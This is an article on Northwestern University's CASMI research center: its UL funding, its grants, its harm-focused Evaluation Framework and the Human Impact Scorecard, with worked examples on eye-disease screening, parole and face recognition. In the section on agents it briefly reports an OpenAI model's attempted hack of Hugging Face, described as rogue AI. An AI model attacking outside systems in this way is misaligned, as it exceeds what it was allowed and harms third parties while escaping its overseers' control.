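# The Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI) at Northwestern University

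## What CASMI is, who pays for it and how it works

The Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI) is a research hub in the McCormick School of Engineering at Northwestern University, near Chicago. The computer scientist Kristian Hammond has directed it since it opened in 2022. Its funding comes from UL Research Institutes, a nonprofit that does safety research on batteries, building fires and, more recently, software. CASMI has paid researchers at Northwestern and about ten other universities to study how artificial intelligence (AI) systems harm people and how developers could prevent the harm.

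In an interview for Northwestern Engineering's *AI Is Fast. AI Is Smart. But Is It Safe?* (2024), Hammond said the center first looks at harm to individuals, larger groups and society, then works out where in a system the harm arose, and then tries to write best practices for avoiding it. "Harm" covers more than crashes and misdiagnoses. One of Hammond's examples is a phone that suggests the next word of a text message. Accepting the suggestion is easy and becomes a habit, so the sender makes fewer decisions about what to say. Hammond did not call this a crisis, but thought that enough such habits could narrow how people see the world.

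CASMI does little work on how to keep control of very capable systems, which is what some people mean by AI safety. In a 2023 interview linked from CASMI's news page, Hammond called the idea that AI could wipe out humanity "shockingly overly dramatic" and a distraction from the real issue.

### Machine learning and its two kinds of error

Most of the systems that CASMI studies rely on machine learning (ML), which means building software by fitting a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. To build a program that finds tumors in scans, for instance, developers collect thousands of scans that doctors have marked as showing a tumor or not. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model, a little at a time, until the model's answers mostly match the doctors'. This process uses whatever patterns separate the two groups of scans, including patterns that hold only for the patients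 or scanners in that collection.

Such a program can report a tumor that is absent (a false positive) or miss one that is present (a false negative). The model usually produces a score, and the developers choose a cutoff above which the program raises an alarm. If they lower the cutoff, the program catches more tumors but also raises more false alarms.

A single accuracy figure can hide which errors a program makes. If 10 out of 1,000 scans show a tumor, a program that always answers "no tumor" is right 99% of the time but misses every tumor. Which error matters more depends on where people use the program. A false positive in cancer screening may lead to an unnecessary follow-up test, while one in a police face search may lead to the arrest of the wrong person. This is one reason CASMI evaluates systems in the setting where people use them, which is the idea behind its Evaluation Framework.

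### From a 2020 partnership to a research hub

Northwestern and UL began working together in 2020 to map the effects of machine learning on human health and safety. They announced the center on February 15, 2022. According to UL Research Institutes' *Underwriters Laboratories and Northwestern University Launch Research Hub Supporting Safety, Equity* (2022), UL committed $7 million over three years, along with expertise and other resources. Hammond said in the announcement that the goal was to "go beyond platitudes and operationalize" safety, that is, to turn it from a principle into steps and measurements that developers and evaluators can carry out.

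The partners planned to fund a first set of projects and start sharing results by the end of the first year. In the second and third years, they would add projects and look for ways to connect the network with industry. Under a model they called "distributed research," the center would coordinate teams at many institutions and circulate their findings.

CASMI officially launched on April 8, 2022, with a ribbon cutting on campus and an online panel that drew 145 guests. The panelists differed somewhat in emphasis, according to Northwestern Engineering's *CASMI Celebrates Launch with Ribbon Cutting, Panel Discussion*. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist then at the University of Washington, argued that testing AI models in the laboratory is no longer enough, because real life is more varied and more adversarial. Brent Hecht, who worked at both Northwestern and Microsoft, wanted researchers to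 spend less effort on identifying problems and more on building fixes that help people quickly. CASMI's program has leaned toward identifying and measuring problems, though some of its grants went to building tools.

### UL and its interest in software

Many people know UL from the mark on light fixtures and appliances that shows a product has passed a safety test. A related but separate organization is behind CASMI. UL's chief research officer, Christopher Cramer, explained the arrangement as it stood in 2022 in *New Member Spotlight*, an interview for UIDP, an association of universities and companies. UL began as a nonprofit in Chicago 128 years earlier, out of efforts to keep the World's Fair from burning down. More than a decade before the interview, it moved its testing and certification work into a for-profit company owned by the nonprofit. About 99% of UL's people worked for the company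 and 1% for the nonprofit.

The company now trades as UL Solutions and sells testing, inspection, advice and certification. UL Research Institutes, which was called Underwriters Laboratories Inc. when CASMI began, does research for the public benefit and provided CASMI's money. A third organization, UL Standards & Engagement, has written nearly 1,700 safety standards since 1903, for products from fire doors to autonomous vehicles.

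However, product testing indirectly paid for CASMI. Cramer said that UL's for-profit business had built up capital over the years and that UL's board had decided to release it for research. UL planned to increase its research spending from $30 million a year to more than $250 million. In August of that year, UL Research Institutes (2022) put the whole commitment at $1.8 billion. CASMI's $7 million was about 0.4% of that.

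Cramer explained UL's interest in machine learning by saying that safety science studies threats to the welfare of individuals or society, whatever causes them. An electric scooter that bursts into flames is an obvious example. Cramer's less obvious example was an AI system that works badly for marginalized groups because its developers had too little data about them. Cramer called that a question of equity and "a safety issue, too". On this view, a biased model resembles a faulty product, and the remedy is the independent testing against a known measure that UL has long applied to products.

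The analogy has limits. A scooter fire is easy to recognize, and engineers can test for the risk before the sale. The harm from a model may appear only in use, and people may disagree about whether it is a harm. Much of CASMI's later work deals with these difficulties.

In the same month that it announced CASMI, UL set up the Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI), which covers machine learning, big data and autonomous systems. Some early documents call it the Digital Intelligence Safety Research Institute, or DISRI. Cramer ran it at first in an acting role, and in September 2022 UL Research Institutes named Jill Crisman as DSRI's executive director (UL Research Institutes, 2022). DSRI has also joined the consortium around the US AI Safety Institute, a government body for AI testing. UL Research Institutes' *Digital Safety Research Institute Announces Participation in Department of Commerce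 Consortium* links that step to UL's 130 years of testing and auditing.

### Who runs the center

Northwestern hosts CASMI and leads its research and operations jointly with DSRI. Hammond, a professor of computer science, is listed as CASMI's director in some documents and as its executive director in others. He also heads Northwestern's master's program in AI and co-founded Narrative Science, a startup whose software turned data into written stories.

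Cramer said at the launch that UL's approach was "not typical for industry working in universities", and that the partners had set up the governance so that they could recruit ideas from anywhere. An advisory board included people from industry and developers of commercial products. According to Hammond, the five outside researchers who led the first projects also sat on a governance advisory committee. Because the center funded these researchers, the committee was not an outside check on it. This arrangement is ordinary enough for a small research network, and it probably helped to build one.

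### Grants, short collaborations and workshops

Grants funded most of CASMI's research. The first projects started in spring 2022, led by researchers at New York University, MIT, the University of Wisconsin-Madison, the University of California, Santa Cruz, and California Polytechnic State University. Each project addressed data, algorithms, the interaction between people and systems, or evaluation.

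An open call for proposals followed in August 2022, and the center made the awards that November. Northwestern Engineering's *Funding New Research to Operationalize Safety in Artificial Intelligence* reports that $2.2 million went to eight projects at seven institutions, with each project eligible for up to $275,000 over two years. Eight grants of $275,000 add up to $2.2 million, so every project presumably got the maximum or close to it. The round was a little under a third of the $7 million UL had promised.

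| Lead researchers | University | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Diakopoulos, with Natali Helberger | Northwestern; University of Amsterdam | Using written scenarios from varied groups of people to anticipate the effects of AI |
| Maia Jacobs | Northwestern | Designing a stress-prediction tool together with pregnant patients |
| Haoqi Zhang | Northwestern | Tools for describing human situations to machines |
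| Stevie Chancellor | University of Minnesota | Safer content recommendations for people with mental illnesses |
| David Choffnes and Christo Wilson | Northeastern University | "Dark patterns", or interface designs that interfere with people's decisions, in AI products |
| Kenneth Holstein | Carnegie Mellon University | How social workers make decisions with AI support |
| Sharon Yixuan Li | University of Wisconsin-Madison | Risks that carry over when developers adapt large existing models to new tasks |
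| Romila Pradhan | Purdue University | Finding and repairing bias in data |

Northwestern researchers led three of the eight projects, and other universities led the rest. Amsterdam was involved through Helberger's work on the scenario project. Across both rounds, the grants supported work at ten universities besides Northwestern. The topics relate to everyday services such as hiring, health care and social media. Only Li's project was mainly about the large pre-trained models that have since dominated AI.

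CASMI PRIME is a smaller scheme that brings together people from different institutions who might not otherwise work together. They spend a limited time at Northwestern on a single question and deliver a specific result. Researchers with an idea or a possible team can approach the center directly. CASMI lists three such projects. Brenna Argall of Northwestern led one on formal specifications for assistive robots, which are precise statements of what the robot should do. Jim Guszcza, a research affiliate at a Stanford center for behavioral science, and Hammond led another on how human decision-making should shape the design of intelligent systems. In the third, Francisco Iacobelli of Northeastern Illinois University worked on a tutoring system for non-native speakers who read little.

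CASMI has also run workshops, which it describes as semiannual. It held four between July 2022 and October 2023: one on data-driven policing, one on what a safety science of AI would look like, one on measurement, and one in Washington on the risk-management guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They were small working meetings, and the one on measurement, in July 2023, had 32 participants from universities, companies and government.

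By 2024 the center was putting more of its effort into speaking to the public. Northwestern Engineering's *Engaging with Lawmakers, Business Leaders to Promote AI Safety* reports that Hammond and the law lecturer Daniel Linna briefed members of two Illinois House committees in February, and that Hammond briefed the Chicagoland Chamber of Commerce in March. Hammond also recorded frequent short commentaries on AI news stories, titled "Notes on the News". Early that year CASMI gave its first prize for a paper on AI incidents to three Purdue University researchers who had built a database of political deepfakes. UL Research Institutes' *CASMI Wins 2024 Chicago Innovation Award* (2024) reports that in November the center won one of that year's 22 Chicago Innovation Awards.

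### How things stand in 2025 and 2026

UL's original three-year commitment ran until early 2025. It is unclear whether UL renewed it. Neither UL nor Northwestern appears to have announced a renewal or the center's closure.

The limited evidence suggests that CASMI has become much less active. As of July 2026, the newest item in the news list on its website was from December 2024. The list shows no workshop after October 2023 and no call for proposals after August 2022. The last item about new research is from April 2024, and most later items are commentary by Hammond. The two-year grants from November 2022 would have run out around the end of 2024, about when the news stops. CASMI may have been winding down, or its staff may have stopped updating the website.

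Hammond is the last director on record. The latest dated items that list Hammond as director are from the end of 2024. Northwestern Engineering's undated page *Inside Our Program* still listed Hammond as director in June 2026, and the engineering school still describes CASMI in the present tense. Universities often leave such pages up for years, so these are weak evidence that CASMI is still operating.

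James Hudgens, who came from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, became president and chief executive of UL Research Institutes on June 23, 2025 (UL Research Institutes, 2025). Digital safety remains one of the organization's fields, and UL Research Institutes' *Our Leadership*, an undated page that already includes Hudgens, lists Crisman among the leaders of its institutes and offices. The organization also runs its own grant program, which offers researchers up to $200,000 a year for up to three years. UL Research Institutes' *Discoveries in Safety Grants* lists digital safety among the subjects the program can fund, but the four topics for 2026 were respirators for emergency crews, battery recycling, and two kinds of pollution from wildfires that reach buildings.

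In the 2022 interview, Cramer said that funding a partner is an effective approach when a field is new to UL, and that UL had done "exactly that" with Northwestern while it built up its own staff and prepared to do more of the research itself. If UL did let the funding lapse in 2025, that would fit this plan and would not necessarily mean that UL was unhappy with the work.

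## How CASMI decides whether a system is safe

An aircraft is safe if it reaches its destination without hurting its passengers or the environment. It is harder to say when a chatbot or a hiring program is safe. In January 2023 CASMI held a workshop on this question, "Toward a Safety Science of AI", for AI researchers, lawyers and safety engineers from other fields. Afterwards, *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, by Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond, set out four possible meanings of "safe". A safe system might cause no harm, do more good than harm, do less harm than whatever it replaces, or just have the potential to do less harm at some point in the future. A driverless car that kills fewer people per mile than human drivers do is unsafe by the first meaning but safe by the third.

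CASMI did not pick one of the four. The workshop's goal was to consider the range of possible harms, "not to have one view on what safety is", Hammond said in Northwestern Engineering's *Defining Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a later meeting at the University of Pennsylvania, still describes safety as dependent on context and less well defined for chatbots.

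CASMI starts with the harms a system can cause and leaves the definition of safety open. Its list of open research questions, *Roadmap for Research on the Human Impact of Machine Learning Applications* (2022), covers immediate harms such as injury, economic loss and discrimination, as well as longer-term social effects such as job loss and disrupted industries.

Einarsson and colleagues sort harms by who suffers them, because the causes tend to differ. Harm to individuals, such as a driverless car crash or a program that fires someone by mistake, usually comes from a bug or an oversight. Harm to groups, such as a hiring program that rejects women, mostly comes from biased data, which people who know the field can sometimes spot before training. Harm to society often comes from software that works as its developers intended. A social media feed that makes people feel worse does each of them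 a small harm, but it is a large problem when it affects millions. Workshop participants thought scale should count as much as severity, though the paper has no formula for combining them.

The paper recommends identifying harms, finding which kinds of system cause them, measuring those harms, repairing existing systems and preventing harm from new ones. Einarsson and colleagues call the last two steps largely speculative, because nobody could yet make owners fix a harmful system. Participants repeatedly suggested audits that would play the same role for AI as the UL mark did for electrical products.

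### Present harms and the risk of extinction

None of these lists includes human extinction. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to CASMI's news list, Hammond responded that month by saying people should focus on current risks. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* gives the usual reason, which is that fear of a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators and researchers from problems such as surveillance and disinformation.

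In a CASMI-funded report, *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, Jenkins and Nericcio (2023) make a more practical complaint about longtermism, which they define as the broadly utilitarian view that the wellbeing of future generations should weigh as much as that of people alive today. Longtermists who study AI look mainly at outcomes that could transform or end human history, so their work gives little guidance on how to measure smaller harms, such as those from a program that predicts whether a convict will reoffend.

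A longtermist could accept all of this and still put extinction first because of the number of lives involved. If extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, reducing its probability by one in a million would save a million lives on average, more than almost any improvement to a parole system could. Others reach the same priority without counting future people. In *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, Kaste interviewed Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for NPR. Soares had spent about ten years trying to make AI go well and thought the field was now moving too fast towards superhuman systems. If he is right, people alive today are also at risk.

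The dispute is therefore partly about timing. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that extreme risks are possible but puts present harms first because researchers have limited resources. It also cites evidence that progress had slowed, an argument that has not held up.

CASMI's approach has a weakness here too. Einarsson and colleagues want to learn about harms partly from databases of past incidents, which suits harms that recur, such as biased hiring, but not catastrophes that have never happened. They concede that a framework of known harms would help developers avoid old mistakes but would not stop them from building new kinds of harmful system.

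### Why the framework is "middle-out"

CASMI's Evaluation Framework is meant to help an evaluator decide whether a particular system is acceptable, which a list of harms does not do. Hammond and others began developing it with UL's support before the center opened. *Separating facts and evaluation* (Jenkins, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents the framework as an alternative to two common approaches to AI ethics.

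"Top-down" work starts from general principles such as fairness and transparency. These apply everywhere but give developers little to act on, because their meaning and importance change with the setting. For example, opacity may be harmless in a model that picks advertisements but could be reason enough for a bank to reject a model. "Bottom-up" work examines one system at a time. It produces precise advice, but the advice is hard to apply to other systems, and nobody could examine every system this way.

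Jenkins and colleagues work at a level in between, the domain, which is a field of practice such as medicine or journalism. They call their approach "middle-out" because from there they can go down, by working out with practitioners what fairness requires in that field, and up, by looking for principles that several fields share.

### Establishing the facts

Evaluators first describe the system without judging it. They begin with where the data came from, who or what is missing, and what changed when developers cleaned and combined them. An input form may have steered people towards certain answers, or two sources may have recorded the same thing differently. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of a system for approving passport photos that was trained only on white faces.

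Evaluators then examine the algorithm, recording which features the developers chose, how they trained and tested the model, and how accurate and opaque it is. They also check how the developers update the model, because its errors can reinforce themselves if its predictions influence the data that later versions learn from.

Finally, evaluators establish what the system does, who relies on it and whether those users can tell when it is wrong. Two products with the same model can differ greatly in how they are used. One might propose an answer, while the other criticizes an answer the user has already given. Evaluators also note when the system hands a decision to a person. They judge later whether that handoff is safe, since it may be fine in a credit assessment and dangerous in a moving car.

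### Judging the facts by goals and values

Jenkins and colleagues define a domain as a group of participants who consciously share an enterprise and roughly agree on its purposes. The idea draws on philosophers such as Alasdair MacIntyre and Michael Walzer, who looked for an activity's standards within the activity itself.

A goal is "an outcome we hope to accomplish in a domain". It is an aspiration, so it may differ from what motivates people, such as money or fame. A value is something practitioners want to promote or preserve while they pursue the goal. A teacher may have the goal of interesting students in a subject and also value honesty, which rules out lying to them. To find goals and values, evaluators ask practitioners why people enter the field, what they praise at award ceremonies and what outsiders expect from them. Professional codes of ethics also help.

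A system can serve a goal and still violate a value. For instance, software that predicts the outcomes of court cases may be very useful to one lawyer while making the justice system less fair.

#### COMPAS and the purpose of parole

The main worked example is COMPAS, a program that uses more than 100 factors to estimate whether someone will commit another crime. Jenkins and colleagues discuss its use by parole boards, which decide whether to release prisoners early. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS tended to overestimate the risk for black people and underestimate it for white people. Other researchers disputed the charge of bias because black and white people with the same score reoffended at similar rates. If ProPublica was right, the system violated the value of fairness.

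Jenkins and colleagues then suppose that COMPAS predicted every future crime perfectly. This removes the complaint that the program makes more mistakes about one group. They think most people would still be uneasy, because parole exists mainly to rehabilitate prisoners and return them to society. A risk score, however accurate, encourages the board to think instead about whether the person will commit a crime, and so draws parole away from its purpose.

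The example shows what the method can add to a test of accuracy, but the conclusion depends heavily on how evaluators describe the domain. Specialists who tested the framework in 2020 listed deterring crime and maintaining order among the goals of law as a whole, and a parole board could cite either one to defend COMPAS. Courts have also used the program in bail decisions, where estimating risk is much closer to the decision's purpose. The claim that most people would feel uneasy is an intuition too, and the paper cites no survey to support it.

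#### Advertisements and news

In the other main example, the software stays the same and the domain changes. Facebook uses algorithms to recommend advertisements that a user will probably like. According to Jenkins and colleagues, that suits the goal of advertising, which is presumably to tell people about products that would improve their lives. Journalism is partly meant to tell people what they need to know, including things they would rather not hear. So an algorithm that selects news by what users want to see works against the goal of journalism, even if it is identical to the one that selects the advertisements.

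A reviewer of the paper asked why Facebook should count as journalism. Jenkins and colleagues replied that about half of Facebook's users regularly got news there, and that Mark Zuckerberg had said he wanted it to be people's main source of news. They admitted that the boundaries of domains need more thought. This is a serious problem for the method, because a company could escape a domain's standard by denying that it belongs to that domain.

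### The trial in November 2020

CASMI's founders tried out the framework at two online workshops, in November 2020 and June 2021. The published findings come mainly from the first, a half-day event with 52 researchers and practitioners. Participants worked in groups of five to eight on law, journalism, business, manufacturing, robotics and two branches of medicine. Each group was meant to include both people who build models and people who work in the field or study the effects of AI. Each group applied the framework to two or three cases.

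The groups produced lists of goals and values, including these:

| Domain | Goals | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Journalism | Adding to public knowledge; checking those in power | Fairness; balanced coverage |
| Law | Equal justice; discovering the truth; deterring crime; maintaining order | Due process; transparency; efficiency |
| Medicine | Diagnosing and helping patients; scientific discovery | Accuracy; affordability; speed; fairness |
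| Manufacturing | Helping clients deliver products | Safety; quality; cost; employee satisfaction |
| Robotics | Making machines that do useful things | Safety; utility |

The published lists also cover education, which had no group of its own, and omit business, which had one. Jenkins and colleagues say the workshops were too short to reach a consensus. They call the result a proof of concept, meaning that people could use it to make meaningful criticisms of a system, given some set of goals and values. The trial supports this modest claim, but it did not test whether two groups would reach the same verdict on the same system, or whether the framework works better than a simple checklist.

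Trade-offs were a major difficulty. A hospital may have to choose between a more accurate model and one whose workings doctors can understand, and the list of values for medicine is not ranked. Evaluators can use the framework to name what they are giving up and defend their choice in moral terms, but it includes no procedure for choosing. Jenkins and colleagues wanted a future method that people without mathematical training could use and that let different professions and cultures weight values differently. They also wanted measurements of human impact, and the Human Impact Scorecard was a later attempt to provide them.

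Participants complained most that the list of noble aims left out profit, which they said is a main reason many organizations adopt machine learning. Jenkins and colleagues did not count profit as a goal because money does not distinguish one domain from another, and because people want it for the sake of other things, whereas health and knowledge may be worth having in themselves. They also intended the framework to counterbalance the pursuit of profit.

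They are less firm about whether to treat profit as a value. At one point they argue for leaving out financial considerations, but in a footnote they accept profit as a constraint, which would make an unprofitable application unacceptable. The second position is more realistic, but it weakens the counterweight, since a company could reject a safer design because it would lose money.

### Can evaluators settle the facts first?

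Some philosophers of technology deny that facts and values can be separated in this way. Developers make value judgments when they decide which data to collect or what to count as an error, so a description of their system already contains those judgments. Jenkins and colleagues accept this but reply that they only want to separate the work of describing a system from the work of evaluating it, because the two need different methods and expertise. The roadmap goes further, calling the fact-finding phase "objective" and the evaluation often "more subjective".

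The July 2023 workshop raised doubts about that stronger wording. It covered sociotechnical measurement, which means measuring a system together with the people and institutions around it. According to CASMI's *Measuring Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, Remi Denton of Google told the participants that "positionality matters", meaning that people's identity and experience affect how they assess AI.

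Denton described a study in which 56 people with disabilities talked with chatbots. When asked for a story about a disabled person completing a task, one chatbot wrote about a man with no legs who becomes a comedian and earns enough to buy new legs. Participants found this style of story tragic and unrealistic, though someone without a disability might have found it uplifting. In another study, people who knew the cultures of Bangladesh, India and Pakistan tested image generators, which failed to recognize well-known subjects from South Asian folklore.

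The chatbot study fits the framework fairly well, since the participants were judging what they read. The image study fits less well. Whether a model can draw a certain folk tale is a matter of fact, but an evaluator who has never heard of the tale would not check, so evaluators' backgrounds can affect which facts they collect.

Mona Sloane, a sociologist at New York University, raised a related problem with hiring software. Sloane and colleagues audited two tools that infer job candidates' personalities and found that both inferred different personalities from the same person's résumé and LinkedIn profile. Sloane objected that even a consistent score might not measure anything real, because psychologists disagree about the whole idea of personality.

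Given these examples, evaluators could start with a fact-finding phase, but they couldn't finish it before considering values, because they would have to return to the facts after hearing from the people affected. Jenkins and colleagues allow for this when they describe evaluation as a continuing conversation with developers and stakeholders.

### Do domains have goals?

At the 2020 workshop, one participant objected: "People have goals; domains do not have goals." The people within a field may also want different things, and someone who processes invoices at a hospital may have no lofty aims. Jenkins and colleagues answer that they are looking for the benefit a field is supposed to provide, which doesn't require the field to have a mind of its own. Experienced practitioners should be able to explain that benefit, and Jenkins and colleagues would settle for an account that most reasonable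 practitioners could accept. Journalists in different countries, for instance, have come to share a broad view of their work.

This answer works well for journalism, law and medicine, which have professional bodies and written codes. Jenkins and colleagues acknowledge that they chose almost only such fields, where the task is easiest, and that cultures may disagree about a field's purpose. Another difficulty is that practitioners have the most say about the goals, while the harm often falls on others. For example, a parole officer and a prisoner may describe the purpose of parole quite differently.

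### General-purpose models and agents

COMPAS does one job. According to Harvard Magazine's *Understanding AI Vulnerabilities*, older AI systems in general also mostly stay within a specific domain, even those that take actions, such as self-driving cars. But a chatbot can explain a diagnosis, draft a contract and summarize the news in one conversation, which makes it unclear whose goals and values apply.

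UL Research Institutes' *Harms and Benefits of Generative AI* describes CASMI's April 2023 panel on generative AI, which Hammond moderated. Later that year, Einarsson and colleagues called language models a significant risk to society because the models can persuade people on a large scale with no assurance that their output is true. According to CASMI, Hammond argued in short commentaries in 2024 that false statements are inherent in how these models work and that the benchmarks for judging the models seem flawed.

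CASMI has said much less about agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The closest comment is from October 2024, when Hammond said that OpenAI's o1 model and Swarm, a tool for coordinating agents, were reminiscent of an earlier era of AI.

Hammond's views had changed little by the fall of 2025. In an interview for *Riding the AI Wave* (Morris, 2025), Hammond said that chatbots "aren't reasoning" and that the most important thing is to understand how people will deploy a system. The article contrasts dramatic fears of rogue machines with everyday problems such as transcription errors in medical records. The remark about reasoning is outdated, as models now solve long and difficult problems, but the point about deployment does not depend on it.

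Jenkins and colleagues noted in 2022 that robotics cuts across other fields, and suggested that a robot could partly "inherit" the goals and values of the place where people use it. The framework could extend to language models in the same way. If a hospital uses one to summarize patients' records, evaluators can judge it by the goals and values of medicine.

This does not help the company that built the model, which has to decide whether to release it before anyone knows all its uses. According to CASMI's *Workshop to Explore Safety Measurement in Artificial Intelligence*, Alwyn Goodloe, a computer scientist who works on aerospace safety, asked at the January 2023 workshop how an engineer can vouch for a system without knowing its purpose. Jenkins and Nericcio later advised evaluators to choose cases that clearly belong to a single domain. This keeps the work manageable but excludes many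 of the most widely used systems.

Agents are even harder to assess because they can cause harm far from where they are deployed. A discussion published by AIhub (2026) started from an OpenAI model's attempted hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, said that such models should count as rogue AI "in some sense", and compared them to a program that damages files before anyone can stop it. Incidents like this make Hammond's distinction between everyday harms and rogue machines less clear.

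An evaluator could still use the first half of the framework to record what such an agent can reach and who can shut it down. The second half fits poorly because the goals of the agent's task may leave out the owners of other computers. Evaluators would need some requirements that hold in every domain, such as a reliable way to stop the system. Jenkins and colleagues meant the upward half of the "middle-out" approach to find such shared principles, but they left most of that work for later.

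## The Human Impact Scorecard

Evaluators can use the Evaluation Framework to name a system's harms and benefits, but not to measure how large they are. Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who helped write the framework, worked on this problem with a grant listed in CASMI's *Projects* as "Exploring Methods for Impact Quantification". In July 2023, after a 15-month project, Jenkins and Nericcio proposed the Human Impact Scorecard, a table that shows, in numbers where possible, how a machine learning application affects selected parts of people's wellbeing.

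Most ratings of AI risk were cruder. Jenkins and Nericcio found that guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the consulting firm Deloitte advised organizations to identify and manage the risks of AI but offered no concrete measures of its effects on people. The usual result was a rating of low, medium or high, which doesn't help a hospital choose between two products rated "medium". It doesn't help engineers much either. One expert told Jenkins and Nericcio that because machine learning works by optimizing numbers, developers could build reliable numbers for moral concerns into a model's training.

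The ratings are crude because the same system affects different people differently, and its effects may have no common unit. For example, a program that removes abusive comments from Facebook might prevent suicides but also delete legitimate political speech. Jenkins and Nericcio propose averaging over large groups to handle the variation between people, and giving each kind of effect its own line in the table to handle the lack of a common unit.

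### From a field's purpose to a measure

The method has three steps. The evaluator first identifies the domain and its goals and values, as in the framework. The evaluator then chooses the parts of human wellbeing that match those goals and values. Finally, the evaluator picks an established measure for each part and estimates how much the system would change it.

The parts of wellbeing come from the capabilities approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed as an alternative to judging a country's progress by its income. A capability is something a person is really free to do or be. Someone who never criticizes the government still has freedom of speech if they could criticize it safely. Jenkins and Nericcio prefer this approach to asking people how happy they are, because people get used to bad conditions and may report high wellbeing even under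 a despotic government.

Their list has twelve capabilities. They adapted eleven from Nussbaum and Sen and added a healthy natural environment. The table below shows some of the measures they suggest for each capability. It combines two pairs of capabilities whose measures are very similar.

| Capability | Suggested measures |
|---|---|
| A full life | Life expectancy |
| Bodily health; bodily integrity | Children's weight for their age; affordability of medicine |
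| Imagination and thought | Literacy; school enrollment; internet access |
| Sensation; emotion | Reported wellbeing; loneliness; drug addiction |
| Practical reason (planning one's own life) | Press freedom; freedom of worship |
| Affiliation (living with others freely and with dignity) | Frequency of social contact |
| Other species | Biodiversity; pet ownership |
| Play | Free time; participation in sports |
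| Control over one's material conditions | Homelessness; share of income spent on rent |
| Healthy natural environment | Air and water quality; access to parks |

People with very different religions and politics could probably accept this list, which is one of its main attractions. The measures are weaker, because many are statistics for comparing countries, and a single app is unlikely to cause a detectable change in biodiversity or life expectancy. Jenkins and Nericcio acknowledge that the capabilities approach was designed for whole countries or large groups, and say that as far as they know nobody had used it to evaluate AI. However, *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) had already discussed how developers could apply the approach to machine learning, and cited the United Nations' Human Development Index as an existing measure of capabilities in health, education and income.

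When no number is available, the evaluator can use words. Jenkins and Nericcio expect that the method will often produce, at best, several qualitative judgments. The scorecard then replaces one rough rating with several, sorted by capability, which is a much smaller improvement than the numerical examples suggest.

### Quality-adjusted life years

All three of the report's worked cases use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life weighted by its quality. A year in perfect health counts as 1, death counts as 0, and a year in poor health falls in between. Ten years at a quality of 0.8 make 8 QALYs. Researchers get the weights partly by asking people how much of their remaining life they would give up to live in full health. *Cost-effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening for diabetic retinopathy in rural China* used such weights for different stages of an eye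 disease.

Jenkins and Nericcio criticize QALYs because a total doesn't account for who receives them, so a program that mostly helps people with good medical care can score better than one that helps people who are worse off. They also find it unclear what should replace health when a system decides prison sentences. They still use QALYs for parole and building security, but only as one line among several.

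### Choosing a program that detects eye disease

In the first case, a hospital is buying a program that detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina caused by diabetes. Like the other two cases, it is lightly fictionalized, and its numbers are illustrations, not findings about real products. When the program misses a case, the patient loses 2 QALYs, the success of treatment falls by 12%, and staff spend 6 additional hours. A false alarm only takes 3 hours of staff time.

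These figures are the same for both vendors, so the choice depends on how often each program makes each kind of error. Jenkins and Nericcio do not give error rates.

To finish the calculation with invented rates, suppose the hospital screens 10,000 people with diabetes and 750 of them have the disease. Vendor A's program detects 94% of the people who have it and correctly clears 88% of those who don't. Vendor B's program detects 88% and clears 94%. Vendor A's rates are close to those of the most accurate model in *Economic evaluation for medical artificial intelligence*. That model detected 93.3% of people with disease that needed a referral and correctly cleared 87.7% of the rest. The study used data from 251,535 people, 7.44% of whom had disease that needed a referral.

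| With the invented rates | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 45 | 90 |
| False alarms | 1,110 | 555 |
| QALYs lost (2 per missed case) | 90 | 180 |
| Staff hours (6 per missed case, 3 per false alarm) | 3,600 | 2,205 |

Vendor A's program saves 90 QALYs and takes 1,395 more hours of work, or 15.5 hours per QALY. Most hospitals would probably accept that, but the scorecard includes no exchange rate between staff time and years of life. Health economists usually take one from another source. The study of screening in rural China used a threshold of one to three times the country's economic output per person, which was $10,255 in 2019. If an hour of staff time costs $100 (another invented figure), each QALY A saves costs $1,550, far below the threshold.

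However, the answer depends on the assumed loss of 2 QALYs per missed case. That may be too high for patients who are screened every year, since the next scan could catch a missed case. If the loss were only 0.1 QALYs, the price would rise to $31,000 per QALY, just above the top of the Chinese threshold, and B would be the better choice.

The cost of a false alarm is also incomplete. Jenkins and Nericcio mention over-treatment when they introduce the case but count only staff time in the table. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Screening for Patients With Diabetic Retinopathy and Age-Related Macular Degeneration*, the protocol for a trial in Taiwan, includes the cost of unnecessary visits to eye doctors and further tests.

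### Parole and face recognition

The second case is about a company whose program predicts whether a prisoner will commit another crime. Its director must decide whether an additional employee should work on training the model or preparing the data. Assigning the employee to training gains 2 QALYs, reduces homelessness by 2% and raises employment by 3%. Assigning them to data preparation gains 2.4 QALYs, reduces homelessness by 3% and raises employment by 4%.

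Data preparation is better on every line, so the director has no trade-offs to weigh. The difficulty is getting the numbers. It is hard to see how anyone could know that one more data engineer would reduce homelessness by 3%, especially since the effect depends partly on whether a parole board follows the program's prediction. Jenkins and Nericcio discuss this problem later in the report. Judges in Kentucky could override a program that advised on bail, and they did so disproportionately for black defendants, who ended up with higher bail.

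The parole scorecard also doesn't address the director's original goal of finding the best balance between false positives and false negatives. Jenkins and Nericcio don't specify whose QALYs they are counting, though errors can harm both prisoners kept locked up because of a false positive and victims of people released by mistake.

In the third case, an officer at the US Department of Homeland Security is choosing a face-recognition system to control entry to a secure building. Product A is more accurate but needs more detailed images and additional biometric data.

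| Capability | Measure | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full life | QALYs saved | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Bodily integrity | Reported sense of security | +2.3 | +1.4 |
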